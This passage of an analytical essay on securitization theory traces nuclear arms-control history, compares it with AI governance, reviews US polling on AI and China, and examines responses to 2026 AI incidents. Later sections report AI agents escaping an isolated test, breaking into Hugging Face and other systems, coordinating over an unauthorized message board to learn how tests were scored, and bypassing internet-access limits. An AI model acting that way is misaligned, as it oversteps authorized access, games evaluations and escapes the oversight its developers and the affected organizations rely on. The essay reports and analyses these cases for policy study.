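The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and the test made officials ask how the United States could get ahead again. It should have strengthened the scientists' position, because two of Roosevelt's science advisers had warned in 1944 that another country might need only four years to catch up. The test also removed one of the main difficulties of 1946, when only one side had bombs to give up.

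One way to respond to the Soviet Union was to build a hydrogen bomb, though nobody yet knew how. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme. All eight members who attended the meeting in October 1949 advised against it. Six of them wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They saw a chance to help limit war by setting an example of restraint, and pointed out that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting all countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

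Fermi and Rabi's proposal avoided the worst problem of the Baruch Plan because it needed no inspectors in the Soviet Union. Other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, just as American aircraft had picked up traces of the Soviet atomic test. Nor had the committee given up on national defence. It asked the government not to develop one particular weapon, but it also recommended making more atomic bombs.

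Acheson, by then secretary of state, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". The Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the subject for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. The committee's report was secret, so its members could not appeal to the public, and Truman was effectively the only enabling audience.

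Kennan, whose telegram had done much to discredit cooperation, also opposed the decision. In January 1950 he wrote a memorandum urging another attempt at international control. Paul Nitze, his successor as head of policy planning, disagreed, and that spring he led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret paper calling for a huge military build-up against the Soviet Union. NSC-68 said the issues involved the fulfilment or destruction "not only of this Republic but of civilization itself". It thus had the same referent object as the scientists' warnings, civilization, but presented the Soviet Union rather than the bomb as the threat.

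Acheson later admitted that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". But Truman withheld his approval until September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South. American military spending then roughly tripled.

### Would Stalin have agreed to anything?

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union would never have accepted international control. Historians generally think that after August 1945 Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and did not much fear an arms race. He also strongly opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb project.

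Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed secrets that the Soviet government considered vital to its survival, so better-informed officials and clearer procedures probably would not have been enough. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who cared far more about the distant future. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

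Soviet refusal convincingly explains why there was no treaty, but it does not fully explain why Americans came to fear the Soviet Union more than the bomb. Much of the shift in American opinion came before June 1946, when the United States first presented a plan that the Soviets could reject. Truman could also have postponed the hydrogen bomb without Stalin's agreement. Soviet physicists were already working on one, so American restraint might not have stopped them, but the advisory committee's proposal would at least have tested whether it could.

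Sears's three variables explain the American side better, although all of them favoured national securitization by 1946. The distribution of power was unstable, because everyone expected the American monopoly to end but nobody knew when. Groves had access to the president and to information that his opponents lacked. Truman had come to believe that concessions would only encourage the Soviet government.

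The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb when Truman endorsed international control in November 1945, and it still had one when he lost interest the following summer. The balance of power may therefore have been a background condition, but it does not explain why he changed his mind. His beliefs did change, and so did the influence of the people around him. The crises over Iran and Turkey had affected those beliefs, so it would be unfair to treat them as a personal quirk.

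Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who use the negotiations of the 1940s as one of their two cases, argue that sovereign states come to treat threats to humanity as permanent. This fits the fate of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, since few requests conflict more with sovereignty than asking a state to hand over its mines. Their earlier work (2023) adds that belief in an indefinite future hides how serious the nuclear threat is and so makes war more likely. But their account has more trouble explaining the timing, because Truman's officials were working within the same system of states when they endorsed international control and when they abandoned it.

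### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) builds on Sears's work but pays more attention to what happened after the bomb was built. It argues that nuclear weapons were a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. In 1945 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most agreed that it did, armies, alliances and careers depended on it.

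The article also argues that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. If war is unlikely in any one year, each government can reasonably hope that the disaster will happen under a later government. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) similarly calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits go mostly to people alive now and its harms fall largely on later generations.

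The growth of the American and Soviet arsenals supports this account. Together they held fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. A government that might have given up seven bombs in 1946 was much less likely to give up thousands that it had promised to use to defend Western Europe.

Lock-in seems a weaker explanation for 1946, when the arsenal was so small. But the army was already shrinking, and American officials doubted that it could defend Europe without atomic bombs. The planners who wanted 196 bombs had begun to depend on them before they were built. So the best time to restrain a technology may end even earlier than one would infer from the size of the arsenal.

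No single explanation covers the whole period. Stalin's attitude is probably enough to explain why there was no treaty in 1946. The spy scandal and the quarrels of that spring better explain when American officials lost interest, and lock-in helps explain why they did not return to the idea once the bomb became far more dangerous.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

Fear of a rival does not always prevail over fear of a weapon. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, did not lead only to more weapons. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. In the same speech he warned that in a nuclear war "even the fruits of victory would be ashes in our mouth". After several days in which either side could easily have started a war, the Soviet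 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

The crisis produced both kinds of securitization. The blockade was an extraordinary measure against a rival. Within a year, the two governments had also adopted measures against the shared danger. Important messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two thirds.

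Kennedy prepared the public for the treaty by describing the horrors of nuclear war and by asking Americans, in a speech that June, to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He reminded them that both peoples breathed the same air. In the theory's terms, he was trying to desecuritize the rival so that the weapon could become the main concern. Truman had moved in the opposite direction in 1946 and 1947.

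The treaty probably had other causes besides the crisis. People had worried about radioactive fallout since an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the nuclear powers had been discussing a ban since 1958. The crisis seems to have given both leaders a reason to finish those negotiations.

The results were also modest. The treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept testing underground. The American arsenal kept growing until 1967 and the Soviet one until the 1980s. The test ban reduced fallout, which benefited everyone, but it did much less to reduce the chance of nuclear war.

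This outcome fits the lock-in argument well. In 1946, when few people had seen what an arms race would involve, officials proposed taking nuclear technology away from national governments altogether. In 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to destroying each other, officials proposed only to move nuclear tests underground. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could also cite the hotline as evidence, since it made living with nuclear weapons safer without addressing whether countries should have them.

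Still, the crisis of 1962 led the rivals to cooperate, which someone looking only at 1946 would not expect. One difference is that by 1962 each side could do terrible damage to the other, even though the United States had many more weapons. The governments also asked much less of each other than in 1946. A communications line revealed no military secrets, and either side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere without sending inspectors.

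### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. Hatz finds that critics often attack the analogy because the technologies differ, but that many researchers use the history to find useful concepts, to learn what failed, or to show that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously, rather than to find a policy to copy.

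The history is most useful as a warning about American proposals that would preserve an American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that rivals will not regard such proposals as fair, even if the people making them sincerely want safety. If an agreement began with a survey of Chinese data centres while American ones kept running, a Chinese official could raise the same objection Wallace did. Aschenbrenner's hope that Washington would win the race and then oversee a safety regime has the same weakness.

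Groves's twenty-year estimate is another reason to be cautious about plans that depend on a lead. The philosopher Toby Ord, also in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their rivals would probably be too close behind.

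It is harder to persuade people that AI is a threat than it was to warn them about the atomic bomb in 1945. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and people could see the photographs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the dangers of AI accidents as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". The atomic programme also belonged to the government, which could have given it up without shareholders' consent. Private companies build most advanced AI, and their systems are already part of the economy, so many more people would lose money if AI were strictly limited.

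An AI agreement would be hard to verify for different reasons than a nuclear one. Uranium is radioactive and comes from mines, whereas computer chips are harder to detect, and anyone can copy a trained model once its weights are public. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker, which argues that governments could reduce the difficulty to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and prepared verification methods in advance.

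Other differences could help those who fear AI itself. An atomic bomb is dangerous because somebody may decide to use it, so warnings about the bomb almost always led listeners to ask who would. In 1946 the obvious answer was the Soviet Union. An AI system that escapes human control could do harm without an enemy giving the order, and it could come from an American company. Someone warning about AI therefore has a better chance of keeping the audience's attention on the technology, as long as the audience believes that AI could escape human control.

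China and the United States are also much closer in AI than the Soviet Union and the United States were in atomic weapons in 1946, so a limit on the most advanced systems would not require one side to give up something the other had never had. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers were less hostile to each other than in the 1940s and knew more about each other, but that was before the American chip controls.

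But close competition may not lead to the kind of stability that helped in 1963. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, so it can accept some limits without feeling much weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a government. If each new system might change the balance of power again, neither country would have an obvious time to stop.

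## Which claim does the American public accept?

In 1945 most Americans wanted countries to promise never to use the atomic bomb, but most also wanted to keep its secret. Polls on AI find a similar combination. When YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When pollsters make Americans choose, large majorities put safety ahead of speed, but pollsters rarely ask what people would give up for safety.

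### How dangerous do people think AI is?

How many Americans see AI as a threat depends heavily on the question. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of Americans said AI would threaten the future of humanity in a national survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025. Gallup offered two descriptions of AI that year, and 49 per cent chose each, according to *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (BetaNews, 2025). In one, AI was "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements". In the other, it was very different from earlier technologies and "threatens to harm humans and society".

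In October 2026 only 33 per cent of 2,545 adults surveyed for ABC News and the *Washington Post* saw a "high risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The drop from 56 to 33 per cent doesn't mean that people had become less worried. AI could threaten humanity's future without causing extinction, for example by putting most people out of work, and somebody may think extinction is possible without calling the risk high.

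More familiar dangers worry more people. In the same October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A year earlier, 77 per cent of 4,446 adults polled were worried about AI stirring up political chaos, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). So a clear majority thinks AI is dangerous, but perhaps a third of American adults, still nearly 90 million people, accept the strongest form of the AI-as-threat framing.

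### How dangerous do they think China is?

In July 2025, about half of Americans called China's development as a world power a critical threat, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, but the question did not mention AI. Gallup asked a more relevant question, whether foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 per cent thought this at least somewhat likely. Only 43 per cent thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

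Gallup did this research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his commission on AI. The think tank wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so it has an interest in the results. Someone who feared AI regardless of who controlled it could also have expected such an attack.

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. In it, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. Together they form a large majority for American leadership, but a speaker who claims that the nation's survival depends on leading needs stronger agreement than "somewhat important".

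Pew also found that 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. Yet fewer than half put a high value on the United States leading, which is a low share if people believe a dangerous rival has overtaken them. Many Americans seem to accept that there is a race but not that losing it would be a disaster.

### Does naming China change the answer?

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. Gallup did so in spring 2025, again with Schmidt's think tank (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News asked a question that mentioned China in December 2025 and a similar one that didn't in May 2026 (Fox News, 2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026. The table gives the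 options as these articles describe them.

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Develop AI "as quickly as possible", even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox, December 2025 (1,001 voters) | "A careful approach" to manage risks to the US | Rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% to 20% |
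| Fox, May 2026 (1,002 voters) | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (1,277 adults) | Develop AI "safely and responsibly" | Stay ahead of "the rest of the world" | 73% to 23% |

The two Fox polls make the best comparison because the same pollsters interviewed the same kind of sample. Naming China made almost no difference to the results. But the wording of the cautious option also changed. In the China version, that option included managing risks to the United States, which gave patriotic voters a reason to choose it. An option described as "careful" or "responsible" is also hard to reject.

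A poll's wording can influence answers further when its sponsor wants a particular result. TIME published a June 2024 poll conducted for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter AI rules. The poll's cautious option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who feared China could choose it for that reason.

Change Research, a polling firm whose clients are mostly progressive, asked about the tradeoff more directly in April 2026, when it polled 2,702 registered voters on stricter AI rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the rules and that more Republicans supported than opposed them. This is awkward for politicians who assume that mentioning China will turn voters against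 regulation. The firm had also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

Respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC rated the importance of each goal separately instead of choosing between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

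The polls suggest that the American public wants AI to develop more slowly in the United States and even more slowly in China. An agreement could achieve this, and perhaps stricter export controls could too. In the May 2026 Fox poll, voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. The question did not name China, and voters might be less willing to accept an agreement with a rival than one with an ally such as Canada. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority now favoured cooperation and engagement with Beijing in general.

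### What experiments can add

An experiment can isolate the effect of mentioning China if it gives randomly chosen groups different framings and then asks them all the same question, whereas a comparison of separate polls also reflects their other differences.

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an argument for staying ahead, a second read a warning that racing could lead to catastrophic accidents, and a third read an appeal to common humanity. The control group read nothing more. All participants then rated two statements, one supporting more spending on military AI and the other supporting cooperation with China even if the United States gave up some advantages.

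People who had read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with military spending, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. Unlike the argument for staying ahead, the warning seems to have made people notice that the two policies conflict. However, even the control group had read about an arms race, so the experiment cannot show how people answer when nobody mentions China. It also took place four years before ChatGPT was released, and nobody rebutted the arguments that participants read.

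*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States, which randomly varied the features of proposed AI regulations to see which ones attracted support. The results could help a legislator design a popular rule, but they do not show whether fear of China would make it less popular. In the accompanying survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, and political ideology made no clear difference. These are correlations, so they do not show that a frightening speech would increase support.

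### Democrats and Republicans

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten humanity's future (April 2025) | 60% | 53% |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction (October 2026) | 40% | 24% |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI (October 2026) | 80% | 54% |
| China's rise is a critical threat (July 2025) | 44% | 66% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (June 2026) | 34% | 54% |

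Democrats are more receptive to the claim that AI is the threat, and Republicans to the claim that China is, but Republicans have not rejected the claim about AI. Most of them want more regulation of AI, even though Trump has called warnings about it a "hoax". The parties disagree more about whether to work with other countries. In the May 2026 Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

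The partisan gap over the danger from AI was 7 points in April 2025 and 16 in October 2026. Voters may have begun to follow their parties' leaders on the subject, as they have on many others. But the two polls cannot prove this, because they used different questions, one of them about the more extreme prospect of extinction.

Age divides Americans even more than party does on whether China is a threat. *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of baby boomers see China's rise as a critical threat, compared with 34 per cent of Generation Z. Pew found that 56 per cent of Americans over 64 rated American leadership in AI as highly important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. If these younger Americans keep their views as they age, a speaker who presents China as the threat will find it harder to persuade the public in twenty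 years.

### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

OpenAI revealed that summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Polls changed surprisingly little afterwards. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change within the margin of error.

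Polls from before the summer had already found widespread concern. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of respondents told YouGov in May that AI was developing too fast. The figure was 64 per cent in the Associated Press poll published in October. In February and March, 65 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and about two thirds said much the same to ABC News and the *Washington Post* in October. Differences between pollsters could easily hide a shift of a few points, but a large, sudden change in opinion would probably have shown up.

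The incidents may have done more to direct attention. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

### What would people give up?

Most of this is what Roe calls moral support. A respondent can endorse slower AI development without paying higher taxes, losing a useful product or accepting a greater risk of war. Some academic surveys cover more drastic measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes an item on "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans. But the item leaves out what Americans might have to accept for the ban to be enforced, such as inspectors in American buildings or a power to punish countries that refuse.

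Americans' behaviour suggests limits to both fears. Gallup found in 2025 that 64 per cent planned to avoid AI in their own lives for as long as possible, yet by December nearly half of the voters Fox interviewed were using it at least monthly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* similarly notes that the public cared strongly about keeping its lead over China but had also made DeepSeek's app the most downloaded in the United States. However, the people who worry may not be the same people who use these products.

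Voters also have more pressing concerns than AI. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, respondents to an Associated Press–NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published, voters most often named the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy.

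The exception was data centres, which more than half of voters called a major factor in their decision, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters passed 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres or related construction. One was an outright ban in Ohio, which is about as much as advocates of a pause in AI development could want from a single state.

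But most voters did not have superintelligence in mind. The same article describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI and its industry. People object to new airports and waste incinerators for the same reasons. The Ohio ban may slow AI development a little, but on this evidence it belongs to ordinary politics, because few of its supporters needed to believe that anyone's survival was at stake.

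### Are politicians closer to one claim than the public is?

Legislators' votes are harder to interpret than survey answers. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Eichen and colleagues see the vote as consistent with public opinion, since 58 per cent of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI. But senators could also have voted to protect states' rights, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. So although the argument about racing China failed to carry the measure, the vote doesn't show that 99 senators feared AI.

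The clearest disagreement is between the public and the president. Trump wants fast development and has said that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But in the ABC News and *Washington Post* poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of it, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. About six in ten Republicans identify with MAGA, so a Republican member of Congress who worries about a primary challenge has good reason to listen to them before the rest of the country.

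## Which framing prevailed after the AI incidents of 2026?

Most of Trump's core supporters still approved of his handling of AI after a summer in which American AI systems had attacked real organizations. Americans could blame a foreign country for their alarm when the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949 and when DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, but the systems at fault in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The following months were a good opportunity for the AI-as-threat framing to prevail in Washington, if it could do so without a much worse disaster.

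### American systems out of control

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they had communicated through an unauthorized message board. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

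Other developers then disclosed similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic said its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Meta and Google also reported incidents. Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* that OpenAI's agents had also hacked into an Australian government portal, in a breach that involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

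These incidents gave people who fear AI a recent example of AI systems doing harm that nobody had ordered, which they had lacked in 2023. But the incidents also resembled ordinary hacking, which companies routinely handle by repairing their systems and calling in auditors. People could conclude from the same attack either that humans were losing control of AI or that OpenAI needed better computer security.

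### What the companies asked for

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Employees of AI companies also published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

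Both titles refer to pace, which suggests that development will continue. Amodei does think the danger is grave. In 2025 he put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His essay has more of the grammar of security than the 2023 extinction statement did, because it gives a reason for acting now and proposes a way out. But evaluators and international talks belong to ordinary regulation, so most of the essay uses a risk-based framing.

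Coordination between companies is the exception. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, so a joint slowdown might need a government exemption. The exemption would be extraordinary by Floyd's standard if people accepted it only because AI was so dangerous.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council that AI could put everyone at risk. The Council is a fitting audience for this claim because it deals with threats to international peace and can impose measures that bind every country. However, the United States and China can each veto those measures, so Altman and Amodei would have had to persuade both Trump and Xi.

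Senator Bernie Sanders made the clearest securitizing move. On the day of the briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency. He asked Congress for much the same prohibition as the one in the 2025 statement, and justified it by saying that experts did not think anyone could control the technology.

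### Trump's refusal to slow down

On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After meeting Xi there, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

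The administration's new name for all artificial intelligence is "super intelligence", or "SI". On 29 September Trump ordered government agencies to use the term wherever the law allowed and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The order would interest securitization theorists because "superintelligence" had until then mostly meant a future system that might escape human control. Under the new usage, a bill to ban superintelligence could sound like a bill to ban the chatbots voters already use. However, Trump may simply like the name, and most news organizations have kept the old one.

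His remarks about winning are not quite a securitizing move. He did not claim that the nation would perish if China won, and he asked people to leave AI companies alone rather than accept an emergency measure. He used the rivalry with China as a reason to keep AI within ordinary politics.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to presenting China as the threat. On 20 November he told CNBC that Chinese AI models were dangerous and that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If he meant every attack, he was wrong, since the year's best-known attacks came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests he meant Chinese models that people use for cyberattacks. Even on that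 reading, when asked about AI dangers four months after the attack on Hugging Face, he named only foreign ones.

### Six responses and the three-step test

| Response | What its supporters presented as the problem | Who had to agree | Was it extraordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses, August and September | Their own models exceeding their authority | Company executives | Unusual for a company, but no public rule was set aside |
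| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September | The conduct of AI companies | The commission | No, it used existing powers |
| California's new AI laws | Harms from AI that a state can regulate | The state legislature and governor | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Models that help attackers or enter systems unexpectedly | The president and six companies | No, it is voluntary |
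| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September | AI incidents that could affect both countries | Trump and Xi | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | "SI-enabled threats" to the United States | The president | No, it plans and consults |

The pauses are the best evidence that anyone accepted the warnings, because pausing was expensive. In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. In late September, after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, the company paused most other work with its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

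Floyd would probably call this securitization, because OpenAI changed its behaviour and gave the threat as its reason. But the company could stop, and can start again, without anyone else's consent. The pauses therefore show what some executives believed, but not whether the government or the public would accept a compulsory stop.

The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, is weaker evidence than its timing suggests. An official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure didn't prompt the inquiry, although the incidents may have widened it.

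California also had an earlier law, signed in September 2025, that required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents. The new laws went through the normal legislative process, which gives them more formal support than any of the federal responses but does not make them emergency measures.

### The White House accord

The administration's main response to the incidents was the accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers. Companies are to monitor what their models can do, including whether they break into other systems, and have an internal team check these controls. An outside auditor then checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the results.

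These measures fit Corry's description of governing a risk, since they treat a rogue agent much as a bank's auditors treat fraud. The accord omits the coordinated slowdown that Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier, and companies can comply with every layer while developing AI as fast as they like. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

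Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that governments might later write its terms into law. The incidents also seem to have changed the administration's policy only slightly. An executive order published in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, had already promised to improve AI security "by working collaboratively with the private sector" and to strengthen "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The outside auditors and board committees went further than the order but kept to the same approach.

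The Super Intelligence Force looks more like a security body. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and made him responsible for planning responses to "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. But Clayton's first tasks were hardly those of a wartime agency. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers.

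A related Justice Department unit is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). None of these categories covers an agent that escapes from an American laboratory without anyone instructing it to.

### Trump and Xi

Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another exchange by November. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control.

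Xi and Trump kept to these positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump had opposed "globalist regulation" earlier that day, but the next day he announced "joint guardrails" with China. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

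These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to international organizations more than to bargains with Xi. He may accept a rule he has negotiated with one other leader and can abandon when he likes. But he would still reject the kind of institution the atomic scientists wanted in 1946, and probably the one China has founded in Shanghai.

The most specific result was an agreement that humans should take part in any decision to start a major military operation. It concerns AI in general, whereas Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 only that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither has said which operations count as major. Both armed forces can continue to automate almost everything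 else. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American use of AI and drones.

Like the hotline of 1963, the agreement and the incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding between two rivals without requiring much sacrifice. They also show that the leaders of both countries now regard some AI dangers as shared, which was not true when Sears finished his dissertation. In his terms, this is a small step towards humanity securitization, but neither leader has put the shared danger ahead of the rivalry. Bessent made the same point when he called the race and the military agreement "two very different" matters.

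### Congress and the midterm elections

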